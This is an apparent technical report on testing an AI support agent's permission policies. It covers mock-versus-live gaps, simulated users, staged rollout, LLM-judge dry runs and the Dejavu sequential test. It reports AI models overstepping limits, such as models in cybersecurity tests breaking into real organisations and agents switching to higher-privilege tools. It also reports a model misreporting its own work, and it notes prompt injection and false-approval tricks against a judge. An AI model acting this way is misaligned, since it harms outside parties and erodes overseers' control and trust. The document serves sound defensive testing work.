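Tests in a mock shop can give misleading results even if the agent never notices that the shop is a mock, because the real shop may respond differently to the same call. A difference matters for permissions if it changes which calls the agent makes, which calls the gateway allows, or what an allowed call does.

### Identities and credentials

Suppose the developer gives the mock gateway an administrator role to get it working quickly. Every order lookup succeeds in the tests, but the live gateway runs under the narrow cloud role, which doesn't cover archived orders, so the agent fails on every ticket about an old purchase. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the mock gateway has a narrow role and the live one has an old, broad key, the mock role will block some calls that the policy wrongly allows and the live key permits.

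The caller's identity can also differ. The shop's permits apply to `Agent::"support"`. If the live helpdesk software starts the agent under the login of the employee on duty, none of those permits match. Any permits for employees apply instead, and these may well allow a $1,000 refund. Request simulation can test both identities, but the developer has to know which one the live system sends.

### Data

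Mock customers tend to have complete records. Suppose the real shop lets people buy without an account, and its database assigns all their orders to one placeholder customer, `guest`. The policy lets the agent read an order if the order's customer matches the ticket's customer. When someone without an account opens a ticket, both values are `guest`, so the agent may read and refund any guest order. The solver's proofs about the policy are still correct, since the two values are equal. A mock shop in which every customer has an account can't reveal the error.

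Foreign orders cause a similar problem. The refund rule compares a number with 200, and a refund of 200 British pounds is worth more than $200.

Before building the mock database, the developer can find some of these cases by checking the real database for missing values, unexpected units and suspiciously common entries, such as a customer with 40,000 orders.

### Tool behaviour and failures

A mock refund tool usually matches its description and never breaks. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary connection errors led agents to switch to tools with higher privileges. Testing with a mock payment provider that never fails will therefore miss needless permissions that the agent would use during an outage.

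Live tools also change. Suppose the payment provider adds an option that refunds the shipping cost on top of the stated amount. The gateway checks the amount, finds $200 and allows a call that pays out $215. The shop has changed nothing, and the tests against the mock tool still pass. A gateway that rejects arguments it doesn't recognise would block the call.

### Timing

Simulated actions often take effect at once. To measure what this can hide, *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran matched scenarios in the smart-home simulator SimuHome and in a real home. The researchers used a camera as an independent check, after first confirming that it could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. They treated a trial without a valid camera reading as missing evidence, not as agreement.

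A pilot test switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. All five trials passed in the simulator, and the home's software usually reported the light as off, but the camera showed it still on every time. Once the lights had time to settle, all 30 trials in that part of the pilot passed.

The simulator also cleared all 240 light trials in the main test. How many of them failed in the real home depended on what counted as success:

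| Condition for success | Failures in the real home, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The change has taken effect when the command returns as complete | 240 |
| The home's software reports the new state at the time of the check | 20 |
| The camera sees the new state at the time of the check | 42 |
| The light ends up in the right state | 0 |

The 42 failures on camera lasted less than a second, so a test of the final state would have missed them all. Zhan and colleagues call the relevant quantity the false clearance risk:

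```
false clearance risk = P(live run fails | simulated run passes)
```

The rate was 42/240 (17.5 percent) for the effect the camera recorded and zero for the final state. A single "success" figure would hide this difference.

Suppose a manager at the shop revokes the agent's right to issue refunds. The control panel shows the change immediately, but the live gateway keeps a copy of the old policy for thirty seconds, during which the agent can still issue refunds. A mock gateway that keeps no copy would block them immediately, so the test would pass in simulation. Likewise, a mock database that records each refund instantly will never let two quick refunds of $150 through, although the real one might.

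#### A second simulator and two other sites

Zhan and colleagues then replayed 160 of the light trials in a second simulator, S5-HES. It gave the same result as the first in every case that both could test. Its clock advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't test checks made after 0.05 seconds, which excluded 40 trials. Accepting only trials that passed in both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 30/160 (18.75 percent) to 21/120 (17.5 percent). This improvement came entirely from excluding the fastest checks, since the second simulator detected no failures that the first had missed. A second mock shop would likewise fail to reveal any mistaken assumption that it shares with the first.

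The failures were fairly predictable from measurements in the home. The researchers fitted a simple risk profile to some scenarios, froze it, and tested it on a door sensor that switched on a lamp, a combination they had not measured physically. In this test, the passes came from the home's real software with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. In all eleven sessions, the profile beat a baseline that ignored the type of success. But in seven of the last eight sessions, held under controlled lighting, a plain table of past delays for each device and action did better than the profile.

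At two other sites, an office and a second home, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in 200 trials for reported completion, reported state or final state. The cameras at these sites were too slow to capture the split-second effects. The relays there report a new state only after the device confirms it, so how a device reports its state seems to matter more than which building it is in. The 17.5 percent from one home therefore does not show how common such failures are elsewhere.

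Other faults in the first home are relevant to stateful policies. The software's record of a television stayed wrong for at least about 160 seconds after somebody switched it on without using the software, and 20 cycles of a door sensor produced 85 recorded changes. If a payment provider duplicated events in this way, the shop's running total could count one $150 refund twice, and the gateway would then refuse the remaining $50 that the customer is entitled to.

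Comparing two environments also requires the agent to do the same thing in both. Two custom-built agents running on a small local model took the planned actions in only 52 to 88 percent of simulated runs. One of them took the planned actions in every run when it used Grok 4.5 through a different service.

### Users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They then compared the results with those from 31 language models playing the same role, using the same GPT-5.2-based agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with a simulated customer.

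The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people, and only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. People were more likely to call the agent ridiculous, while several models politely tried another approach. Simulated customers also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at the start, whereas a real person might write only that she wants to return something.

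This last habit can hide a missing permission. If every mock customer provides an order number, the agent never has to search for an order by name, and a policy based on the mock runs won't allow that search. If the developer then adds a broad search permission in a hurry, the agent may see the orders of everyone called Sarah. Because mock customers are polite, the runs may also understate how often the agent attempts a second refund. A mock Maria who accepts $200 for her lamp puts less pressure on the agent than a real Maria who writes six angry messages. The study measured completed tasks, not violations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

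Newer or more capable models do not reliably make simulators closer to people. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues described the known differences in the simulator's prompt. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

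They also criticized the benchmark's automatic score, which compares the final database with the expected one. Human participants considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures. Such a score can't distinguish an unfinished task from a correct refusal, like declining to refund Maria's full $350.

Simulation can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success rate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent completed them with simulated customers, then had people in four countries play the customers in the same tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39 percent of the time on tasks it had completed 60 percent of the time in simulation. A developer therefore can't correct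 simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the success rate across all 115 retail tasks from 67 to 75.9 percent.

The gap also varied between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group. The agent model is old, so the percentages are out of date, but the shop could check for the same pattern in wrongly denied requests. Tests in a mock shop where all customers write alike will miss the problem if the agent explains a policy's denials badly to some customers.

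Checking whether a simulated customer is realistic is also difficult. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the faults, and their combined scores rated users who accepted broken work above the unmodified ones. The researchers' new set of checks found all ten, but this is weaker evidence because they also chose the faults. Their data came from people building apps and documents with agents, but a simulated customer who accepts anything would be equally harmful in the shop, because it would thank the agent even if the gateway wrongly blocked a receipt.

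### Network reach

If the agent in an isolated mock shop tries to email customer data to an outside address, the email fails because the shop has no outside connection. This looks like a successful block from the outcome alone, even if the email rule is missing. The gateway's log would show whether a rule blocked the email.

The live network may also contain systems that the mock one lacks, such as a backup server with last year's orders. Testers can't learn from a mock run whether the agent would connect to a system that isn't there. They can place decoys at those systems' addresses in the mock network, which accept and record connections but hold only invented data.

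### The rules in force

Sometimes the developers change the rules on purpose. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe a system for controlling robots in which the rules depend on an environment profile:

```
active rules = Π(environment profile, organisation's policy, human authority)
```

The example profile for simulation has relaxed limits on force and requires no human approval. The profile for a real robot has stricter limits and requires that the robot be able to return to a safe state. In a space shared with people, some actions need approval and some areas are off limits. Keeping these rules in separate profiles lets a company move an agent between environments without rewriting it. Relaxing the limits in simulation makes sense for robots, since a simulated arm can't injure anybody, but a test under the simulation profile then covers different permissions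 from the ones that apply in live use.

The shop might do the same by raising the mock refund limit to $1,000, so that tests don't stop and wait for a manager. The solver can compare the two versions. If the mock policy permits everything the live policy permits, the live policy denies every request that the mock policy denied. But the agent will meet more denials in live use, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents take forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route is blocked. A test under looser rules can therefore underestimate both workarounds and lost work. If the live policy allows requests that the mock policy denied, no mock run has shown what happens when those requests succeed.

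Averages across profiles can also be misleading. Qin and colleagues ran the whole evaluation in simulation and set the chance of detecting a violation during execution to 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, depending on the profile. With equal numbers of runs under each profile, the expected average is 60 percent, and they measured 61.3 percent. A robot that always works under the least sensitive profile would have a detection rate much closer to 30 percent.

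Profiles also create a new risk. If someone deploys the shop's gateway with its profile still set to "simulation", the $1,000 limit applies to real money. The developer should run the last round of mock tests under the live profile, and read the profile and other settings back from the live gateway, since an engineer may have changed them by hand.

### How far the violation rates can differ

A simple bound connects these differences to the violation rate. The total variation distance between live and simulated runs is the largest difference in probability that the two environments give to any set of runs A:

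```
TV = max over A of | P_live(A) − P_sim(A) |
```

The total variation distance between simulated and live runs is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of runs in the two environments. The runs that contain a violation are one such set, so if the distance is at most ε, the violation rates differ by at most ε. With a violation rate of 1 percent in simulation and ε = 0.05, the live rate can't exceed 6 percent.

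Small differences at each step can add up over a long run. Suppose that, after any given history, the distributions of the next step differ by at most ε. Imagine a live run and a mock run side by side, matched as closely as possible. As long as they have been identical so far, the chance that they part at the next step is at most ε. After T steps:

```
P(the runs have parted) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

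ε = 0.002, T = 50:   1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%,   Tε = 10%
```

A simulator that is wrong about one step in 500 could misstate the violation rate by up to 10 percentage points on tasks of 50 steps. With 300 clean mock runs, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the mock violation rate at 1 percent, but the live rate could be as high as 11 percent. With 30,000 clean runs, the limit on the live rate falls only to 10.01 percent. Beyond a certain point, the developer gains more from improving the simulator than from running it longer.

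This is a worst case in which every run that differs from its twin ends in a violation. Most differences are harmless, such as a parcel arriving on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Harmless differences can even make the distance useless as a measure. If every mock customer is called Test User and no real customer is, a run includes that name with probability 1 in the simulated shop and 0 in the live one, so ε is 1. The developer can avoid this by comparing only a summary of each run, such as its calls, amounts and recipients, provided the summary still determines whether a violation occurred.

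#### Why ε is hard to measure

Published comparisons can give a minimum for ε in particular cases. In the study with 451 people, the success rates differed by 14.2 percentage points for the most lenient simulated customer, so ε for whole runs was at least about 0.14, apart from sampling error. For the light trials in SimVerity, ε was at least 0.175. A program that classifies runs as mock or real also gives a minimum. If it is right 60 percent of the time on an even mix, ε is at least 0.2. If it does no better than chance, ε may still be large, because a better program might tell the runs apart.

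The bound needs the maximum difference across all of a run's possible outcomes, which is much harder to get. A run has a great many possible outcomes. For a single yes-or-no outcome that happens about half the time, the shop would need about 480,000 observations from each environment to estimate the difference to within 0.002. Attackers can also seek out the situations where the two environments differ most.

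Most awkwardly, the measurement requires live runs of an agent and policy that haven't gone live yet. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, illustrate this with a simulator that Amazon's researchers use for inventory orders. They could measure its error only by comparing it with completed deployments. Its figures for the total volume of incoming goods were off by 13.2 percent on average in one deployment of about 20,000 products, and by 11.8 percent in another of about 100,000. (These are errors in a forecast quantity, not total variation distances.)

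The simulator's error also depended on the policy. In the first deployment, the simulator matched reality better for products whose orders the new policy controlled than for products under the old one. The ε the shop measures under this month's refund rules may therefore not hold under next month's.

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful. A forecasting model that Wang and colleagues trained on simulated data predicted the real volumes better than one trained on real data from earlier policies. In the second deployment, it reduced the error by 12.5 to 18.7 percentage points.

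### When a simulation reaches live systems

A mock environment can also have access to real systems without its testers knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. The models' prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

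Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure. The third involved a company's public application. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until late July. The two organisations it had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything.

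The models' judgement was an inconsistent safeguard. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, one persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and one stopped. Anthropic is right to call the cases mainly an operational failure, although it concedes that one model went too far regardless of what it believed. The prompt described a restriction on internet access that nobody had put in place.

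Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the fictional company in one scenario had the same name as a real domain, which Irregular's staff had not noticed. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Thousands of trial runs could easily have passed without an incident, but trying once to connect to an outside address before the first run would have revealed the open connection.

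Other companies' models had reached the internet through the same environment. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and confirmed in a statement that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed person who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. According to Irregular, these disclosures all concern the issue that Anthropic disclosed first. They are therefore evidence of one configuration error with several victims, and don't show how often separate testers make such errors.

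A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong in a different way. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack, but according to OpenAI it didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI counted 19 events in which models from two companies went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with real outside services. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. A network rule that allowed only approved download sites would probably have prevented much of this, but it would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

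The simulation's rules made these mistakes more dangerous. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Looser rules are reasonable in a simulation only if nothing in it can reach a live system.

The shop could make the same mistake by copying its live configuration into the mock shop with the real payment key still in it. The agent would then refund real money under a $1,000 limit. Either blocking the network or giving the mock shop only credentials that live services reject would prevent this. It is best to do both, and to have a script confirm before each run that an outside connection and a live refund both fail.

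Nobody can register an invented domain name ending in `.test`, because the internet's naming authorities reserve that ending for testing, but an agent may recognise it and conclude that the shop is fake. A realistic name avoids that clue but may belong to somebody. Irregular recommends checking names again before every run, since someone may have registered the domain after the developer wrote the test.

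## Releasing the agent in stages

Suppose the support agent has passed its mock runs, and a script has confirmed that the live gateway refuses a $201 refund. If the shop switched on all the agent's permissions at once, any problem with real customers, records or payment delays could affect every ticket. It can get the same evidence at less risk by widening the agent's rights in steps:

| Step | New evidence | Harm it risks |
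|---|---|---|
| Dry run on live traffic | How the policy would answer real requests | The policy blocks nothing, so a forbidden call takes effect unless another control stops it |
| Enforcement with read-only rights | What the agent does after real denials, and which records it needs | The agent discloses data, or a faulty rule keeps it from helping customers |
| Full rights on a small share of tickets | What real refunds and emails lead to | Wrong refunds and leaks on those tickets |
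| Wider rights | Rare cases, heavy load and determined attackers | Losses that grow with each added right and ticket |

### A dry run with a language model as the judge

Enforcing the shop's ban on sending customer data outside requires interpreting free text, which an exact rule can't do. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, are meant for rules like this. The developer writes a rule in English, and a language model applies it to each tool call without translating it into a policy language. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, the model receives the user's request, the conversation, the available tools, the rules and the proposed call. It checks whether the call follows the rules and fits the user's request. If the call fails either check, the system replaces it with a denial message that gives a reason.

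Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. It also stops the agent from following hidden instructions in a document to delete draft forecasts, because the user never asked for the deletion.

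The judge's verdicts may vary, so Google recommends reviewing them in a dry run before enforcing them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the log gives the judge's reason for each verdict. The developer reads these reasons, rewrites any rules that led to wrong verdicts, and then turns on enforcement.

A short dry run can miss an occasional error. If the judge wrongly denies 2 percent of receipts, the chance of seeing no denial among 50 receipts is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Repeating a sample of the logged calls in a test project would show how much the judge's verdicts vary.

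Denials can be absent for other reasons too. Google's judge doesn't evaluate streamed model responses, so the developer should check that every tool call has a verdict. The policy may also be too broad. In a Google tutorial on a related access control, the sample dry-run log contains only allowed requests, but every agent in the project has access to every registered destination.

Some errors appear only when a user lies, so a dry run will miss them if no user does. Google Cloud's advice on writing rules describes a marketing agent that needs a manager's approval to start a campaign. The user writes that her manager has approved it, and the judge accepts this as documented approval. That may be tolerable among colleagues, but the support agent's users are customers. If Maria writes that a manager has approved $350 for her lamp, the judge might accept that too. The shop should take approvals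 from its own records and enforce the $200 limit with the exact rule in its gateway.

#### Keeping the dry run safe

*Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode*, from the small open-source project AI Agent Assembly, compares a dry run to rolling back a database transaction. The comparison could mislead a hurried reader, because a dry run doesn't undo changes as a rollback does. If the agent refunds $350 during a dry run of the refund limit, the customer keeps the money.

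The shop therefore needs another control. The shop can enforce the refund and order rules from the start, since the solver has already checked them, and put only the email rule in dry run. During the dry run, the agent can save its emails as drafts for an employee to send. When an existing policy changes, the gateway can enforce the old version while it logs the decisions the new version would make.

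Google applies dry run to the whole connection between the gateway and the judge, not to individual rules. A developer who switches back to dry run to fix one rule would also stop enforcing the others on that connection, so it is better to fix the rule in a separate project.

A call must also pass all of Google's other controls, such as access policies and content filters. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends that, before enforcing any of them, users compile one report of everything that the controls in audit mode would have blocked.

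### Why enforcement produces different runs

Suppose the refund limit is in dry run. The agent refunds Maria $350, the log records that the limit would have denied the refund, and she closes the ticket. If the limit were enforced, the agent might offer $200, forward the ticket, or issue $200 and then $150. The log contains none of these calls because the agent had no reason to make them.

The log is a reliable guide to enforcement only up to the first would-be denial in each run. Until then, the agent receives the same responses in both modes. The two modes can therefore differ only in runs that reach a denial, and for any outcome A:

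```
| P_enforced(A) − P_dry(A) |  ≤  P(a dry run contains a would-be denial)
```

If 40 of 1,000 tickets contain a would-be denial, enforcement can change the share of tickets that are solved, or that have leaks, by at most about 4 percentage points, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the policy's verdicts are consistent and that one ticket doesn't affect another. The developer can recreate those 40 tickets in the mock shop with enforcement on and see what the agent does next. Counting individual would-be denials is less useful, because a run with ten of them might stop after the first under enforcement, or grow to thirty attempts.

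Switching from dry run to enforcement can also change how the system handles failures. In Google's tutorial, the dry-run settings let a request through if the authorization service doesn't respond within a second, but the enforcement settings block it. Under enforcement, a slow service would therefore block legitimate requests even if every verdict in the dry run was correct.

### Enforcement with read-only rights

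In the next step, the gateway enforces every rule, but the agent can only look things up and propose actions. An employee issues the refunds and sends the emails. The shop learns whether the agent can find archived orders and guest purchases, and how it reacts when the gateway refuses a lookup. It can also compare the agent's proposed refunds with those that employees decide on.

An agent with read-only access can still do harm. If it can read one customer's order while chatting with another, it can disclose that order in a message, so employees should at first check its replies as well as its proposed actions.

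*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which more than 20 agents help run the network equipment in hundreds of data centers. The agents may inspect devices but are permanently barred from changing them. When an agent finds a fix, it hands the work to a playbook, a fixed workflow that engineers have reviewed and tested. An agent has only the rights that appear in all three of these sets: those of the person it works for, those of its own role, and those the current situation allows. For example, a rule may allow access only during an active incident and to at most ten devices.

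Over eight months, the system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts it detected. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized writes and a wrongful denial rate of 0.3 percent of legitimate operations, which would be one or two denials a day at about 450 agent operations a day. Most denials concerned the values in a call rather than the choice of tool, which is a good reason to check arguments as closely as the shop does.

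These figures come from the system's own developers, and the absence of unauthorized writes to devices mostly follows from the design. The agents can write to telemetry and corporate systems, according to the paper's access table. Still, the design would suit the shop. The agent would only propose the order and the amount, and a small program could issue refunds of up to $200 after checking the order's running total. The agent could propose a refund to someone who doesn't deserve one, so its judgement would still need testing.

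### A small share of tickets

The agent then gets its full rights on, say, 2 percent of the shop's 1,000 daily tickets. This stage is the first to test the consequences of its actions, such as a refund that stays pending for two days or a customer who replies angrily to a receipt. If each ticket concerns one order and the limit on the total works, 20 tickets can cost at most $4,000 a day in refunds. The damage from a leaked email has no such limit, so the shop might keep employees in charge of outside emails for longer.

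Software should choose the customers at random. If employees give the agent the tickets they consider easy, the company will learn little about how it handles the rest. Choosing customers rather than tickets also keeps Maria's second complaint about the same lamp with the agent that handled her first one.

The 3/n rule assumes that the developer fixes the number of tickets in advance, but she will probably look at the results every evening and be tempted to expand the agent's permissions after a good week. Repeating an ordinary statistical test as results come in makes her more likely to stop on a lucky streak.

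### Dejavu

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) present Dejavu, a method that allows such repeated checks and estimates how a new controller would behave in live use before it has acted there. They developed it for reinforcement learning, where "policy" means a controller's way of choosing actions, not a permission policy. A controller counts as safe if its average cost per run, which can be the number of violations, stays within a limit.

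Dejavu works as follows:

1. A baseline controller that is already known to be safe runs live. Dejavu records each situation, action and cost.
2. Developers train a candidate in a simulator and then freeze it. They may not use the baseline's live records to train or choose it.
3. Dejavu reweights the records to estimate the candidate's cost. Actions that the candidate would take more often than the baseline count for more, and actions it would take less often count for less.
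4. A sequential test checks the estimate as new runs arrive.
5. If the test passes, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise the baseline stays, and Dejavu reuses its records for the next candidate.

The weight at step t is a product over all the steps so far:

```
weight(t) = product over steps i = 0 … t of
            P(candidate takes action i) / P(baseline takes action i)
```

Suppose the baseline issues a full refund on 20 percent of tickets, the candidate would do so on 40 percent, and one full refund in ten is a mistake. In 1,000 tickets, the baseline issues 200 full refunds, of which 20 are mistakes. Each mistake gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the estimate for the candidate is 40 mistakes in 1,000 tickets. This is correct, since the candidate would issue 400 full refunds and one in ten would be a mistake.

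The sequential test resembles a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. It starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each run:

```
new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (m − Y))
```

Here Y is the run's reweighted cost and m is the limit, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The developer has to set the size of the bet, λ, before she knows the run's result. The capital grows when Y is below m and shrinks when Y is above it. If the candidate's average cost were at or above the limit, the bets would gain nothing on average, and the capital would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. For an error rate α, the threshold is 1/α. The guarantee covers the whole series, so the developer can check as often as she likes and stop when the capital reaches the threshold.

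The risk would normally grow with each release, so Dejavu sets a total error rate for all its tests. It gives half of this to the tests under the original baseline, a sixth to those under the next, a twelfth to those under the one after that, and so on. These shares sum to one, and a test that releases its candidate passes its share on to later tests. In the experiments, the chance that any controller ever in use would exceed the limit was at most 10 percent, including 2.5 percent for the possibility that the original baseline was unsafe.

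The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more live data to pass it, but it doesn't make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. So the shop wouldn't need to know ε, the distance between its mock and live environments.

#### Results

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and a walk across a frozen lake. They deliberately made each training simulator too optimistic and ran each method with 20 random seeds. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method that also tests candidates on a baseline's records was safe but hardly improved its controller. A method that trained directly in the live environment earned the most reward but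 often exceeded the safety limit.

The "live" environments in these experiments were simulations too. Twenty runs per task could hardly confirm a 10 percent limit on their own, so the guarantee rests mainly on the proof. Dejavu also needs a lot of data, which Tangri and Calliess name as its main weakness. It was allowed 10 million live steps on each robot task and 1 million on the lake.

#### Applying it to a language-model agent

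| What Dejavu needs | Difficulty for the support agent | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each action under both agents | A hosted model may not return it, and the same refund can follow from many different reasoning texts | Have software choose from a short menu of actions with recorded probabilities |
| A baseline that sometimes takes every action the candidate would take | A read-only agent never issues a refund | Give the baseline the same right on a few tickets |
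| Weights with a known upper limit | Small differences multiply over a long run | Reweight only one or two decisions per ticket |
| Independent runs under fixed conditions | Customers return, attackers adapt and suppliers change their tools | Choose customers at random and restart the test after a change |
| A reliable cost for each step | A judge may miss a leak | Have people audit a sample |

If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take each of 50 actions in a run, the run's final weight is 1.2^50, or about 9,100. One such run would outweigh thousands of others. Dejavu caps the weights, but if the cap takes effect, the estimate of the candidate's cost can be too low, and the guarantee no longer holds. The average weight at each step should be 1, so a lower average after capping is a warning.

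Dejavu's need for overlap is the most serious obstacle to using it for permissions. If the live agent has never issued a refund, reweighting can't show what happens when the agent issues one. The method could help the shop replace one agent with another under the same permissions, but the shop can't use it to decide whether to approve a new permission.

The sequential test is much easier to borrow. The shop can apply it to the agent's own violations on the small share of tickets, without any weights. With a violation limit of 1 percent, 95 percent confidence and the largest bet that Dejavu allows, each clean ticket raises the test's capital by about 0.5 percent and each violation halves it. The agent passes after 595 clean tickets, or about 30 days at 20 a day, and each violation adds about 138 clean tickets to the wait. The agent acts live before it has passed, which gives up Dejavu's main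 attraction, but the developer can look at the results every evening.

### Wider rights

A good record with one permission is weak evidence about another. An agent that has issued refunds of up to $50 without trouble hasn't handled tickets where it could refund $200, and fraudsters may not have thought it worth targeting. The shop should raise either the limit or the share of tickets the agent handles, but not both at once, or it won't know which change caused a problem. Each increase needs a new test period and an easy way to restore the earlier settings.

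Some rights may be unsuitable for an agent whatever its record. Malik and colleagues require more approvals as an operation becomes riskier, and their agents can't start the process for the riskiest changes, even after a long clean record. The same reasoning would keep the shop's agent from changing its own permissions or the bank details for refunds.

### Changes that call for a new test

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
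|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The agent attempts different calls or reacts differently to denials | Mock runs, then a small share of tickets |
| Tools | A call has new arguments or side effects | Schema check, request simulation and mock runs |
| Policy | The permit set becomes too large or too small | Solver comparison, request simulation, mock runs and a dry run |
| Compiler | The same policy produces different settings | Comparison of old and new output, and test requests to every target |
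| Live settings | The gateway no longer enforces the tested policy | Comparison with a fresh compilation, and test requests |
| Language-model judge | The same rule produces different verdicts | A dry run on calls with known answers |

The shop can store a fingerprint of each component with the test results and halt a release if a component no longer matches its fingerprint. Tuan and Sanyal's trust certificate does something similar for an agent's code, model and ontology. Fingerprints don't detect changes in how people use the agent, however. The vendor Revolgy's *The CTO’s guide to governing AI agents on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* points out that people give an agent new kinds of tasks as they discover uses for it. A regular retest, perhaps every quarter, would catch some of these gradual changes.

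A newer model can be worse at staying within its permissions. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the scope of its authorized task without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization.

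The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks might have thought it was simply better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the model. It gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The news reports contain no violation rates, so the size of the decline is unclear.

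### Turning live denials into test cases

Every live denial is a request that a real agent made for a real customer, often one that no tester had thought of. Suppose a customer asks the agent to send a receipt to her accountant, and the gateway blocks the email because the address isn't on her account. The developer can turn this into a test as follows:

1. Ask someone who knows the business whether the denial was right. The shop might decide to allow such receipts once the customer has confirmed the new address while logged in.
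2. Add the request to the request simulation with the correct answer. If the rule has to change, confirm with the solver that the new version stays within its ceiling, and replay recorded requests to see which other answers change.
3. Build a mock ticket with the same starting state and record what the agent does after the denial.
4. Replace the personal details but keep whatever caused the denial, here an address that isn't on the customer's account.

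The developer should keep some of these tickets aside for testing the next version.

Denials can't show what the policy wrongly allows, so the shop also has to review complaints, compare refunds with its accounts, and have someone read a random sample of allowed calls each week.
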